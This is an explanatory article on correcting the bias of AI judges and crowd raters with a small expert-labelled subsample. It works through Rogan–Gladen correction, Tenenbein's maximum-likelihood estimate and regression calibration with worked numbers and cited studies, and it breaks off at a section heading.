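# Using a small expert-labelled sample to correct biased AI judges and human raters

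## Why cheap labels need an expert check

Developers of AI systems often need to know what share of a system's outputs meets some standard, such as how many of its medical answers are correct or how many of its replies break a safety policy. Experts can judge each output, but their time is expensive and there are thousands of outputs. So developers usually use a cheaper rater, either an AI judge, which is a large language model (LLM) that reads an output with grading instructions and returns a verdict, or a crowd of people without expert training. Both make mistakes, and the mistakes rarely balance out, so the total is wrong too. A statistical method much older than AI judges can correct this. Experts label a small sample of the same outputs, and developers measure the cheap rater's error on that sample and use it to correct the total.

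*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of who needs such totals. A company may want to certify that enough of its coding assistant's programs are correct. A hospital system may want to know how common biased language is in its clinical notes. One team used GPT-4 to look for such language in 50,000 emergency-department notes, and human reviewers verified what the model had flagged. In both cases the goal is a statement about the whole collection, so the accuracy of any single rating matters little. A rater can be good on single items and still give a poor total, or the reverse.

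### The set-up and a running example

Suppose an auditor has N = 10,000 answers from a chatbot and wants to know what share of them experts would pass if they read them all. That share is the target quantity, θ. An AI judge reads all 10,000 answers and gives each a judge label, Ŷ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The expert label, Y, is an expert's verdict on the same answer. It counts as the truth here, although experts also err, as a later section discusses.

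The judge passes 66% of the 10,000 answers. The auditor then picks 200 of them at random and sends them to experts. These n = 200 answers, which now have both labels, are the validation subsample. Every answer had the same chance of going to an expert, called the inclusion probability, π = 0.02. The auditor knows π exactly because the auditor set it. This design, which combines cheap measurements of every item with accurate measurements of a chosen subset, is called double sampling or two-phase sampling.

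The expert-labelled subsample has several names. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) gives the usual distinction in medical statistics, where a "validation subset" has an error-free second measurement and a "calibration subset" has one with random error but no bias. Writers on AI evaluation use the terms more loosely, often applying "calibration set" or "gold-standard sample" to expert labels that they treat as the truth.

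The 200 pairs of labels in the example fall out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Expert fails | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The experts passed 120 of the 200, or 60%. The judge passed 132 of the same answers, or 66%, which happens to match its rate on the full 10,000. (A real sample would rarely match so neatly, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

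### Bias and sampling error

The experts' 60% comes from only 200 answers, so it has sampling error, meaning that another random 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or about 6.8 percentage points, so the expert labels alone give a 95% confidence interval for θ of about 53% to 67%. Halving the margin would take four times as many expert labels.

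The judge's 66% has little sampling error. It has none as a description of how the judge labels these 10,000 answers, because the judge labelled all of them. If the auditor treats the answers as a sample of everything the chatbot might write, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, and with a million answers it would be 0.1. But the judge's figure also has bias, which is the gap between θ and the figure that the procedure gives on average. More judge labels do not reduce this bias. If the true rate is 60%, a million labels from this judge will still give an estimate of about 66%.

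Statisticians check intervals by their coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated samples. For a 95% interval, that should be 95% of the time. The interval around the judge's rate, roughly 65% to 67%, would practically never contain a true rate of 60%, and collecting more judge labels only narrows it around the wrong number. The experts' estimate is right on average and its interval has about the right coverage, but the interval is so wide that it also contains the judge's 66%.

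*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists several causes of bias from earlier work on judges that choose between two answers: the order of the answers, their length, and whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The wording of the judge's prompt can also bias the verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of generated answers fixed and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the worked examples in the judge's prompt. A mix skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a video question-answering benchmark, with no gain in agreement with people. An equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. The study used a single pair of answering model and judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But every item in a run shares the same prompt, so judging more items does not average out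 a bias that the prompt introduces.

### What the raw pass rate measures

For pass/fail labels, two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity, q1, is the chance that the judge passes an answer the expert passes. Specificity, q0, is the chance that the judge fails an answer the expert fails. In the example, q1 is 108/120 = 0.90 and q0 is 56/80 = 0.70. This judge is lenient because it fails one good answer in ten but passes three bad ones in ten.

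The answers that the judge passes come from two places. A share θ of all answers is good, and the judge passes a fraction q1 of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is bad, and the judge passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two gives the expected raw pass rate, p:

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

With the example's numbers this is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, the judge's 66%. Subtracting θ from both sides isolates the bias:

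p − θ = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ

The first term on the right is the share of answers that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share that it wrongly fails. The two are equal at θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). When θ is lower than this, there are enough bad answers that wrong passes outnumber wrong failures, so the raw rate overstates θ. When θ is higher, the raw rate understates it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge with these same error rates, for which the crossing point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

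| True pass rate θ | Expected raw rate p | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | +26 |
| 30% | 48% | +18 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

When the true pass rate is 75%, the raw rate is also 75%, even though the judge mislabels 15% of the answers. The table also shows that the raw rate changes less than the true rate. Rearranging the formula gives p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J = q1 + q0 − 1 is Youden's J, a measure of how well the judge separates good answers from bad. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, whose pass rate does not depend on θ. Here J is 0.60, so a true improvement of ten percentage points raises the raw rate by only six.

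Random errors in pass/fail labels can bias the total, just as systematic errors can. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the usual distinction between the two. Systematic error pushes labels in a consistent direction, as when a model scores higher than people across the board, and random error does not. But random errors don't always cancel. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are good and a judge flips one verdict in ten at random. It wrongly fails about 10 of the good answers and wrongly passes about 90 of the bad ones, so it passes about 18% of the answers when only 10% are good.

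The auditor can't work out θ from the judge's labels alone, however many there are, because different combinations of θ, q1 and q0 give the same raw rate. A raw rate of 66% fits both the example's judge with θ at 60% and a stricter judge, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90, with θ at 80%. Evans, Guttman and colleagues describe the same problem with doctors' diagnoses in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*. Estimating the error rates requires outside information, either prior knowledge about the rater or a subsample with true labels. Once the auditor has q1 and q0, solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction.

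### Why high agreement does not license substitution

Most teams that use AI judges collect some human labels but use them poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the common routine. Researchers get expert ratings on a convenience sample and compute how often the judge agrees with them. If the agreement rate clears some threshold, they report only the judge's ratings from then on, and the expert ratings play no part in the result.

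An influential early paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It concluded that such judges were a scalable way to approximate human preferences. Researchers still validate judges by measuring their agreement with people. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models go beyond what the user asked for, reports a weighted kappa of 0.50 between its GPT-5.4 judge and crowd workers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It calls moderate-to-substantial kappa the "typical shape" of judge validation. It says that the judge is not interchangeable with people, but that it is good enough for comparing aggregate pass rates.

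Kappa cannot support that conclusion, as the running example shows. The judge and the experts agree on 108 + 56 = 164 of the 200 answers, which is 82%, with a kappa of about 0.62. The judge qualifies by the usual standards, so the auditor reports 66%, the same figure the judge gave before any expert had read the answers.

Agreement depends on the total number of errors, while bias depends on the difference between the number of wrong passes and the number of wrong failures. In the example, the judge makes 24 wrong passes and 12 wrong failures. These 36 errors put agreement at 82%, and the 12 extra wrong passes put the bias in the sample at 6 points. If all 36 errors had been wrong passes, agreement would still be 82% but the bias would be 18 points, and if they had split evenly, the bias would be zero. So 82% agreement only guarantees that the bias in the sample is between −18 and +18 points.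 A judge with higher agreement can also be more biased. With 20 wrong passes and no wrong failures, a judge would agree with the experts 90% of the time but overstate the pass rate by 10 points instead of 6.

Kim also argues that an overall agreement figure can hide large differences between kinds of item. In a study of empathic communication by Kumar and colleagues, weighted kappa between experts and an LLM ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Kim adds that researchers seldom justify the size of the sample on which they compute agreement, and that a judge may agree with experts while measuring a different quality, if the two happen to be correlated in the sample.

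Agreement is still a reasonable way to choose between two judges or to notice that a prompt has broken, and Kim allows that the routine may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarking. But a team that computes agreement already has the labels it needs to correct its total. In the table, the correction uses the 24 and the 12.

### From household surveys to AI judges

Double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, began as a way to save money on interviews. In the 1930s, American survey researchers wanted to know what families spent, but finding out took long, costly interviews, while asking about income was cheap. So they asked a large random sample of families about income, sorted them into income classes, and interviewed a smaller sample drawn from those classes. At a conference, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox described this method to the statistician Jerzy Neyman and asked how large each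 sample should be, given the cost of each kind of question. Neyman worked out the theory in a 1938 paper. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (Lumley and Chen, 2022) traces two-phase sampling back at least to that paper.

Neyman had already laid the foundations of design-based inference. A design-based estimator is valid because the investigator knows each unit's probability of being sampled, so it doesn't need a correct model of the population or, here, of the judge. In the best-known example, from 1952, Horvitz and Thompson weighted each sampled unit by 1/π, where π is its probability of selection, so a unit with a one-in-fifty chance of selection represents fifty units. However, the early theorists cared mostly about which units entered the sample. *Sample survey theory and methods* recounts that they largely ignored measurement errors.

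Medical statisticians had to account for labelling errors because diagnoses are often wrong. Bross showed in 1954 that misclassification biases an estimated proportion. In 1970 Tenenbein proposed correcting this bias with double sampling, which applies a fallible classifier to everyone and an error-free one to a subsample, then estimates the error rates from the cases with both labels. This became a standard design for measuring how common a disease is. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the typical strategy when a perfect but expensive test exists.

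Epidemiologists also learned to give the expensive test to a larger share of some groups than others. In a 1998 German health survey, which *Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany* draws on, participants filled in a short screening questionnaire for mental disorders. The survey team then sought full interviews with everyone who screened positive and a random half of those who screened negative. Each interviewed person from the negative group therefore had to count double. Without this weighting, the survey would have made mental disorders look more common than they were. Begg and Greenes warned in 1983 that when the result of a cheap test decides who gets the accurate one, the analysis has to take that into account.

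Another technique from the same field is regression calibration. Nutrition researchers, for example, may have cheap but error-prone self-reports of diet for a whole cohort and biomarkers for only a few people. They use the data from those few people to estimate how biomarker values relate to self-reports, then replace each self-report in the cohort with the biomarker value it predicts. An auditor of an AI judge would use the validation subsample to estimate how expert labels relate to judge labels, then replace each judge label with the predicted expert label.

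AI evaluation researchers adopted the design under newer names. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), which averages the machine's labels over all items and subtracts their mean error on the validation subsample. A refinement, PPI++, also tunes how much weight the machine's labels get. Kim explicitly links this approach to the older work and treats the LLM judge as the first stage of a two-stage sample. The human ratings are the quantity of interest, and the judge's ratings are auxiliary data.

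How much the judge labels improve precision depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the expert labels and the best prediction of them from the judge labels. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.39. The effective sample size measures the gain. It is the number of expert labels that would give the same precision if the auditor used them alone. If the judge guesses at random, ρ² is zero and 200 expert labels have an effective sample size of 200. A better judge raises that number, provided the method uses both sets of labels well.

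## Correcting a pass rate from the judge's error rates

The correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening takes the formula for the expected raw pass rate, p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, and solves it for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The numerator subtracts the pass rate the judge would produce if every answer were bad, which is 1 − q0, or 30% in the running example. Dividing by the denominator, J, then rescales the result to the scale of θ. The judge in the example passed 66% of the answers, so the corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 60%.

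Researchers who use classifiers to count things call the same formula the adjusted count method. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it under that name.

### What dividing by J costs

The auditor has to estimate all three inputs. The raw rate p comes from the N judged answers, q0 from the m0 answers in the validation subsample that experts failed, and q1 from the m1 answers that they passed. If the estimate of p is one point too high, θ comes out 1/J points too high, which is 1.67 points in the example. One point too much in q0 raises θ by (1 − θ)/J points, and one point too much in q1 lowers it by θ/J. Squaring these slopes, multiplying each by the variance of its input and adding up gives the large-sample variance:

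Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

| Source of error | Before dividing by J² | After | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate, from 10,000 answers | 0.000022 | 0.000062 | 3% |
| Specificity, from 80 answers | 0.000420 | 0.001167 | 59% |
| Sensitivity, from 120 answers | 0.000270 | 0.000750 | 38% |
| Total | 0.000712 | 0.001979 | 100% |

The total corresponds to a margin of ±8.7 percentage points, compared with ±6.8 from the 200 expert labels alone. With the correction, the 200 expert labels and 10,000 judge labels together give an effective sample size of about 121, so the auditor would have done better to ignore the judge. More judge labels would hardly help, since they reduce only the figure in the first row.

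The corrected estimate loses precision quickly as the judge gets weaker, because dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 2.8 when J is 0.6 and by 25 when J is 0.2. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.09 for one judge, Mistral Large, grading another model's answers to biology exam questions. The 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25, which includes zero, where the correction is undefined. Fiedler recommends checking and reporting J before trusting any corrected figure, and cites a 2003 result by Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

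The formula can also return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the products that language models recommend exist in a given catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a set of agent conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The share of conversations flagged, p, is therefore zero, so the corrected defect rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's error rates are.

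### Tenenbein's better use of the same labels

The auditor in the running example drew the 200 answers at random, so the fact that 120 of them were good is evidence about θ. Rogan–Gladen doesn't use this evidence, because the counts of 120 good and 80 bad answers enter the formula only as denominators for q1 and q0.

Tenenbein's 1970 paper on double sampling used maximum likelihood instead. This means choosing the values of θ, q0 and q1 that make all the observed labels, inside and outside the subsample, as probable as possible. With pass/fail labels there is a direct solution. The auditor can describe the same data by p and two other rates: how often experts pass an answer that the judge passed, and how often they pass one that the judge failed. All N judge labels help to estimate p, and only the subsample helps with the other two, so the auditor can estimate each one separately and combine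 them:

θ = p × (good share of judge's passes) + (1 − p) × (good share of judge's failures)

In the example this is 0.66 × 108/132 + 0.34 × 12/68 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. Both methods give 60% because the judge happened to pass the same share of the subsample as of the whole collection. When those shares differ, so do the estimates. Suppose the judge had passed 70% of the 10,000 answers, with the subsample unchanged. A gap of four points is unremarkable for a random sample of 200. The Rogan–Gladen method assumes the whole gap arose because the subsample has too few good answers, so it divides the gap by J and adds the result to 60%, which gives 66.7%. But the judge may also, by chance, have made fewer wrong passes than usual on those 200 answers. Tenenbein's estimate allows for both explanations and comes to 62.6%.

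Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate in a form that shows the gain directly:

Var(θ̂) = θ(1 − θ)/n × [1 − (1 − n/N)·ρ²]

The part before the bracket is the variance from expert labels alone. The bracket is never above one, so in large samples adding the judge cannot increase the variance. In the example, ρ² is 0.385 and the margin is ±5.4 points, for an effective sample size of about 321. When judge labels are plentiful, the Rogan–Gladen variance for the same random subsample is 1/ρ² times Tenenbein's, or 2.6 times here, so Rogan–Gladen has a lower variance than expert labels alone only if ρ² is above one half.

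On real data the difference can be much larger. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. It treated the votes as the truth and gave each method 10% of them, fewer than 50 votes per pair. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points wide, so they were almost uninformative. Maximum likelihood gave intervals of 27 to 30 points with about the right coverage, and so did some prediction-powered estimators that a later section ranks.

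All this assumes that judge labels cost almost nothing. Bekmetjev and colleagues found that spending the whole budget on the expert was often better than double sampling when the cheap rater cost a fifth as much as the expert and had sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. That could matter for crowd workers, but an AI judge usually costs far less than a fifth as much as an expert.

### Intervals and tests on AI judges

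Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen, because it stays valid when the expert-labelled answers have a different pass rate from the judged ones, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. They contribute an interval and a sampling plan for it.

The variance formula above is unreliable with few labels. If a judge passes all ten of the good answers in a small subsample, the estimate of q1 is 1 and its estimated variance is zero, even though q1 is still uncertain after ten labels. Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed for disease surveys in 2014. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of q1 and q0, so 10/10 becomes 11/12. It also adds about two of each to the count behind p and shifts the interval's centre slightly. In the running example, q1 goes from 108/120 to 109/122 and q0 from 56/80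 to 57/82, and the interval is 51.0% to 68.8%, almost the same as without the adjustment.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) instead gives each error rate a Bayesian probability distribution, so that a class with no observed errors still contributes uncertainty. With 48 expert labels for each of two systems, its interval for the difference between them ran from −15 to +20 points. *AuAu* uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the annotated examples along with the model outputs. This is convenient, but if the judge made no errors in a class, redrawing from that class will never produce an error.

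To test their interval, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the one in the running example. Each simulated audit had 1,000 judged answers and 200 expert labels, split evenly between good and bad answers. They ran 10,000 audits at each of 21 true pass rates from 0 to 100%. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 pass rates.

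They then estimated the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and users' votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and tried to recover the win rate in the other 90%.

| Model | Win rate by human votes | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 97% | 21.0 |
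| Claude-v1 | 78.6% | 95% | 26.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.1% | 99% | 17.8 |
| Alpaca-13B | 35.8% | 96% | 19.3 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30.0% | 97% | 25.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.9% | 99% | 26.7 |

The coverage is good and the correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals are wide. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 are six points apart, and intervals of 21 and 26 points are too wide to tell them apart.

The noise that the correction adds can do more harm than the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues also checked how often each method put all six models in the right order. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never gave the right order, while the corrected ones gave it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered the share of splits with the right order from 86% to 46%. The corrected ranking did better only when they raised the share of votes used for calibration to 40%, where it was right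 in 75% of splits, against 61% for the raw ranking.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether a team with a fixed number of expert labels should use them to correct a judge or just average them. They plotted the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges, from GPT-4.1-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, using Arena votes on Alpaca-13B's answers. None of the seven produced a corrected estimate with lower variance than the expert labels alone, though the stronger judges came closer. The result also depends on the task, since GPT-4.1-mini did produce a lower-variance estimate on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of preferences between answers.

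That line is the condition from the previous section, ρ² above one half. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time to meet it at even one pass rate, and a judge that is right 90% of the time meets it only for pass rates between about 17% and 83%. The requirement that the seven judges failed comes from Rogan–Gladen. But with a random subsample, every judge that did better than guessing would have improved Tenenbein's estimate somewhat.

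### Splitting the labels before anyone knows the class

Since the variance depends separately on m0 and m1, an auditor might gain by choosing them. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a pilot of, say, ten good and ten bad answers, which gives rough values of q0 and q1. The auditor then divides the full budget so that

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

In the running example, following the rule means using 94 bad answers and 106 good ones. In the simulations, the rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

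However, nobody knows whether an answer is good until an expert reads it. Lee and colleagues say only that the auditor can sometimes influence the mix of good and bad answers. The auditor can do this when the questions have an answer key or there is an archive of old expert labels. An auditor could also write bad answers on purpose, but the judge may catch planted mistakes more easily than natural ones. Otherwise, the experts have to keep reading until they have found enough answers of the scarcer kind. If 40% of answers are bad, finding 94 bad ones takes about 235 readings. By then the auditor also has 141 good ones and no reason to discard any.

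Selecting answers by the judge's verdict, as a stand-in for their true class, is worse. Suppose the auditor sends experts 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. In the running example, about 82 of the first group and 18 of the second would turn out good. The unweighted estimates of q1 and q0 from this sample would both be 0.82, when the true values are 0.90 and 0.70. Rogan–Gladen would then return 75% for a collection whose true pass rate is 60%. An auditor who knows about this problem can correct it by weighting each answer by 1/π.

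A simple random sample avoids these difficulties and is almost as precise. In the example, moving from the random sample's 80 and 120 answers to the recommended 94 and 106 reduces the margin only from 8.7 points to 8.6. When the pass rate is extreme, the best split can be much more precise than an equal one, but a random sample is then nearly as precise as the best split. With the same judge, a true pass rate of 10% and plentiful judge labels, an equal split has a variance about 75% above the minimum. A random sample, with roughly 180 bad answers and 20 good, is within about 1% of the minimum. A random sample also lets the auditor use Tenenbein's estimate, which fixed class sizes rule out.

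Lee and colleagues also estimate that about 200 expert labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is a poor guide for budgeting because it comes from a case where the corrected pass rate is zero. It assumes q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.9 and a raw pass rate of 30%, and a judge with that specificity passes 30% of answers when all of them are bad. The interval looks short because more than half of it lies below zero and the method cuts that part off. Even so, their published formula gives an interval from 0 to about 13% with 200 labels split equally, and it takes roughly 360 labels to get below 10 points. At the running example's pass rate of 60%, where nothing is cut off, the same judge and method would need about 560 labels, compared with about 370 if expert labels were used alone.

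### More than two categories

When a judge gives grades instead of a pass or fail, the same reasoning applies with a table of error rates, the confusion matrix C. Its entry in row a and column b is the chance that the judge gives grade a to an answer that deserves grade b. If θ is now the list of true shares, one per grade, and r is the list of shares the judge reports, then r = C·θ, and the correction is θ = C⁻¹·r. With two grades, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula, and the determinant of C is J. If the judge can't tell two grades apart, C can't be inverted, which is what happens with two grades when J is zero.

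Lee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated conference papers, with a simulated judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale and 200 papers with known true scores. These are the average counts over ten runs:

| Score | True count | Judge's count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Reject | 150 | 127 | 150 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 322 | 280 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 312 | 265 |
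| Accept | 200 | 157 | 195 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43 | 57 |

The correction mostly fixes the three scores where the judge was furthest off. For "weak reject", the corrected count is about as far from the truth as the raw count, but in the opposite direction. It also varies a lot between runs. The standard errors that Lee and colleagues report imply that the corrected "weak reject" count in a single run is typically off by nearly 40 papers. It varies this much because the auditor has to estimate 30 error rates from 200 labels, and only about ten of those labels fall in each of the rarest grades. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or, if the grades are ordered, assuming that the judge is never off by more than a grade or two.

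### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

Almost all the uncertainty in these estimates comes from not knowing q0 and q1 well. The variance formulas of Shen and colleagues imply that the margin in the running example would fall from ±5.4 points to ±1.5 if the auditor knew both exactly. To try to capture part of that gain, their method maximises the same likelihood as Tenenbein's but restricts each error rate to a range computed from the expert labels. The range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% chance of containing the rate given the labels, if all values were considered equally likely beforehand. In the example, the ranges would be roughly 0.64 to 0.75 for q0 and 0.86 to 0.92 for q1.

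The bounds often have no effect. In the variation above where the judge passed 70% of all answers, maximum likelihood moves q0 to 0.66 and q1 to 0.92, both just inside their ranges. The bounds matter when a small or unlucky subsample would otherwise move the estimates outside those ranges.

Shen and colleagues tested the method by estimating the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and the share of unsafe answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more expert labels would. A second version sorts the answers into three groups by how confident the judge was and estimates each group separately. It reduced mean squared error by up to 23% on the first task and by more than 30% on the second when expert labels were scarce.

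If the bounds exclude the true values, the estimate is biased, and adding labels does not remove the bias unless the bounds change. When failures are rare, the judge's false-alarm rate matters most. With 5% of answers failing, a mistake in that rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the rate at which the judge catches failures. Bounds computed from the data are looser when labels are few, which reduces the risk of excluding the true values, but they reuse the same expert labels and so add no new information about the judge. Shen and colleagues prove their theory only for fixed error rates, and their experiments measure the error of the estimate, so whether a 95% interval built this way would contain the true pass rate 95% of the time remains an open question.

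## Regression calibration: predicting expert ratings from judge scores

Rogan–Gladen starts from how often the judge passes good and bad answers. Regression calibration works in the opposite direction, predicting an expert's rating of an answer from the judge's score. Tenenbein's estimate already did this for pass/fail labels. In the running example, it replaced each pass with 108/132, or 0.82, and each fail with 12/68, or 0.18. Regression also works for scores on any scale and can use other facts about an answer, such as its length or the system that wrote it.

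### The original method in epidemiology

*Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* credits Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman with bringing regression calibration to epidemiologists. They published the method in 1989 to correct for errors in an explanatory variable. Suppose nutrition researchers use self-reports of diet to study how much a nutrient raises the risk of a disease. Noise in those reports makes the relation look weaker than it is, because some people who report a high intake really have an average one.

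To correct for this, the researchers measure true intake, T, in a subsample and regress it on reported intake, X, which gives a slope λ. If risk rises by β per unit of true intake, it rises by only λβ per unit of reported intake, so Rosner and colleagues divided the observed risk slope by λ to estimate β. With λ = 0.4, an observed slope of 0.2 becomes 0.5. In 1990 Carroll and Stefanski instead replaced each reported intake with the true intake predicted from it, E(T | X), before running the analysis. The two methods agree exactly in a linear model and approximately in a logistic one, according to *Using surrogate biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology*.

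*Causal Selection of Covariates in Regression Calibration for Mismeasured Continuous Exposure* (2022) presents both versions as corrections for non-differential error, meaning that once researchers know someone's true intake, the reported intake adds no information about the disease. When this assumption is false, calibration can make estimates worse. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* used waist size as a cheap stand-in for fat around the organs and estimated how strongly that fat is associated with insulin resistance. The full accurate data gave 27%, raw waist size gave 30%, and standard regression calibration with a random subsample gave 67%. One plausible reason is that waist size also reflects fat elsewhere in the body, which may be independently linked to insulin resistance.

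### What changes when the outcome is mismeasured

An AI judge mismeasures the outcome. Statisticians have studied this case less, as Shaw and He (2018), in *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure*, and Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, both point out. It also has different consequences. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, simulated 50,000 small trials of an iron supplement that raises haemoglobin by 6.9 g/L:

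| Error in the haemoglobin readings | Average estimated effect | Trials that miss the effect | False positives if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 20% | 5% |
| Random noise (classical error) | 6.9 | 38% | 5% |
| Noise, and 5% too high in both groups (systematic) | 7.2 | 37% | 5% |
| Noise, and 5% too high in the treated group only (differential) | 13.3 | 0.1% | 48% |

Noise in an explanatory variable flattens the slope, but noise in the outcome only makes the estimate less precise. Differential error, which differs between the groups being compared, is far worse. For example, haemoglobin averages about 120 g/L, so a 5% error in one group adds 6 g/L to a between-group difference of about 7 g/L. A judge has differential error if it gives different scores to two answers that experts rate equally, because of which system wrote them.

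Nab and colleagues correct these errors by regressing the error-prone measurement Ŷ on the true value Y, Ŷ = a + b·Y, and solving for Y. With pass/fail labels, a is 1 − q0 and b is Youden's J, so this is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is unstable when b is small, because solving for Y divides by b.

Regression calibration regresses Y on Ŷ, and for a single average it doesn't need non-differential error at all. It relies on an identity:

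θ = E[Y] = E[ E[Y | Ŷ, X] ]

The auditor uses the validation subsample to fit a function f(Ŷ, X) that predicts the expert label, then applies it to all N answers and averages the predictions. X is anything the auditor knows about every answer besides the judge score Ŷ. The identity still holds if the judge favours long answers or one system's answers.

However, the relation between judge scores and expert ratings must be the same in the subsample as in the whole collection. Ackerman and colleagues consider this plausible for a random or other probability sample, but doubtful for a convenience sample. The share of good answers matters in particular. Suppose the auditor in the running example had fitted the calibration on an old set of answers, only 30% of them good. With the same error rates, the calibration would predict 0.56 for a pass and 0.06 for a fail, and would estimate that 39% of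 the answers in the collection are good when the true share is 60%.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found the same weakness in their own calibration method. They used 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers with a true win rate of about 51%. Their estimate was 14 points too low when they changed the win rate in the calibration data to 30%, and 14 points too high when they changed it to 70%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within a point of the true win rate throughout, because the judge's error rates did not change.

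### A worked example with scores from 1 to 5

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers from 1 to 5, and experts rate a random 200 of them on the same scale.

| Judge's score | Share of all answers | Mean expert rating at that score | Share × expert mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.2 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.5 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 40% | 3.2 | 1.280 |
| 5 | 25% | 4.1 | 1.025 |
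| All | 100% | | 3.045 |

The judge's mean score is 3.70, and the calibrated mean is about 3.05. Most of the difference comes from the top two scores. The judge gives 40% of answers a 4, but experts rate those answers 3.2 on average, which accounts for about half of the difference.

The calibrated scores are averages, so they vary less than real expert ratings. None is above 4.1, although experts may have given plenty of 5s. An auditor therefore can't count high calibrated scores to find the share of answers that experts would rate 5. To estimate that share, the auditor has to record whether each expert-labelled answer got a 5, then fit a calibration that predicts this from the judge score.

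Ackerman and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a made-up group of ten cancer patients, the recorded times until the disease progressed are 3.5 months too long on average. Subtracting 3.5 months from every time corrects the mean but gives two patients negative times, which would distort a median or survival curve.

### Linear, isotonic and spline fits

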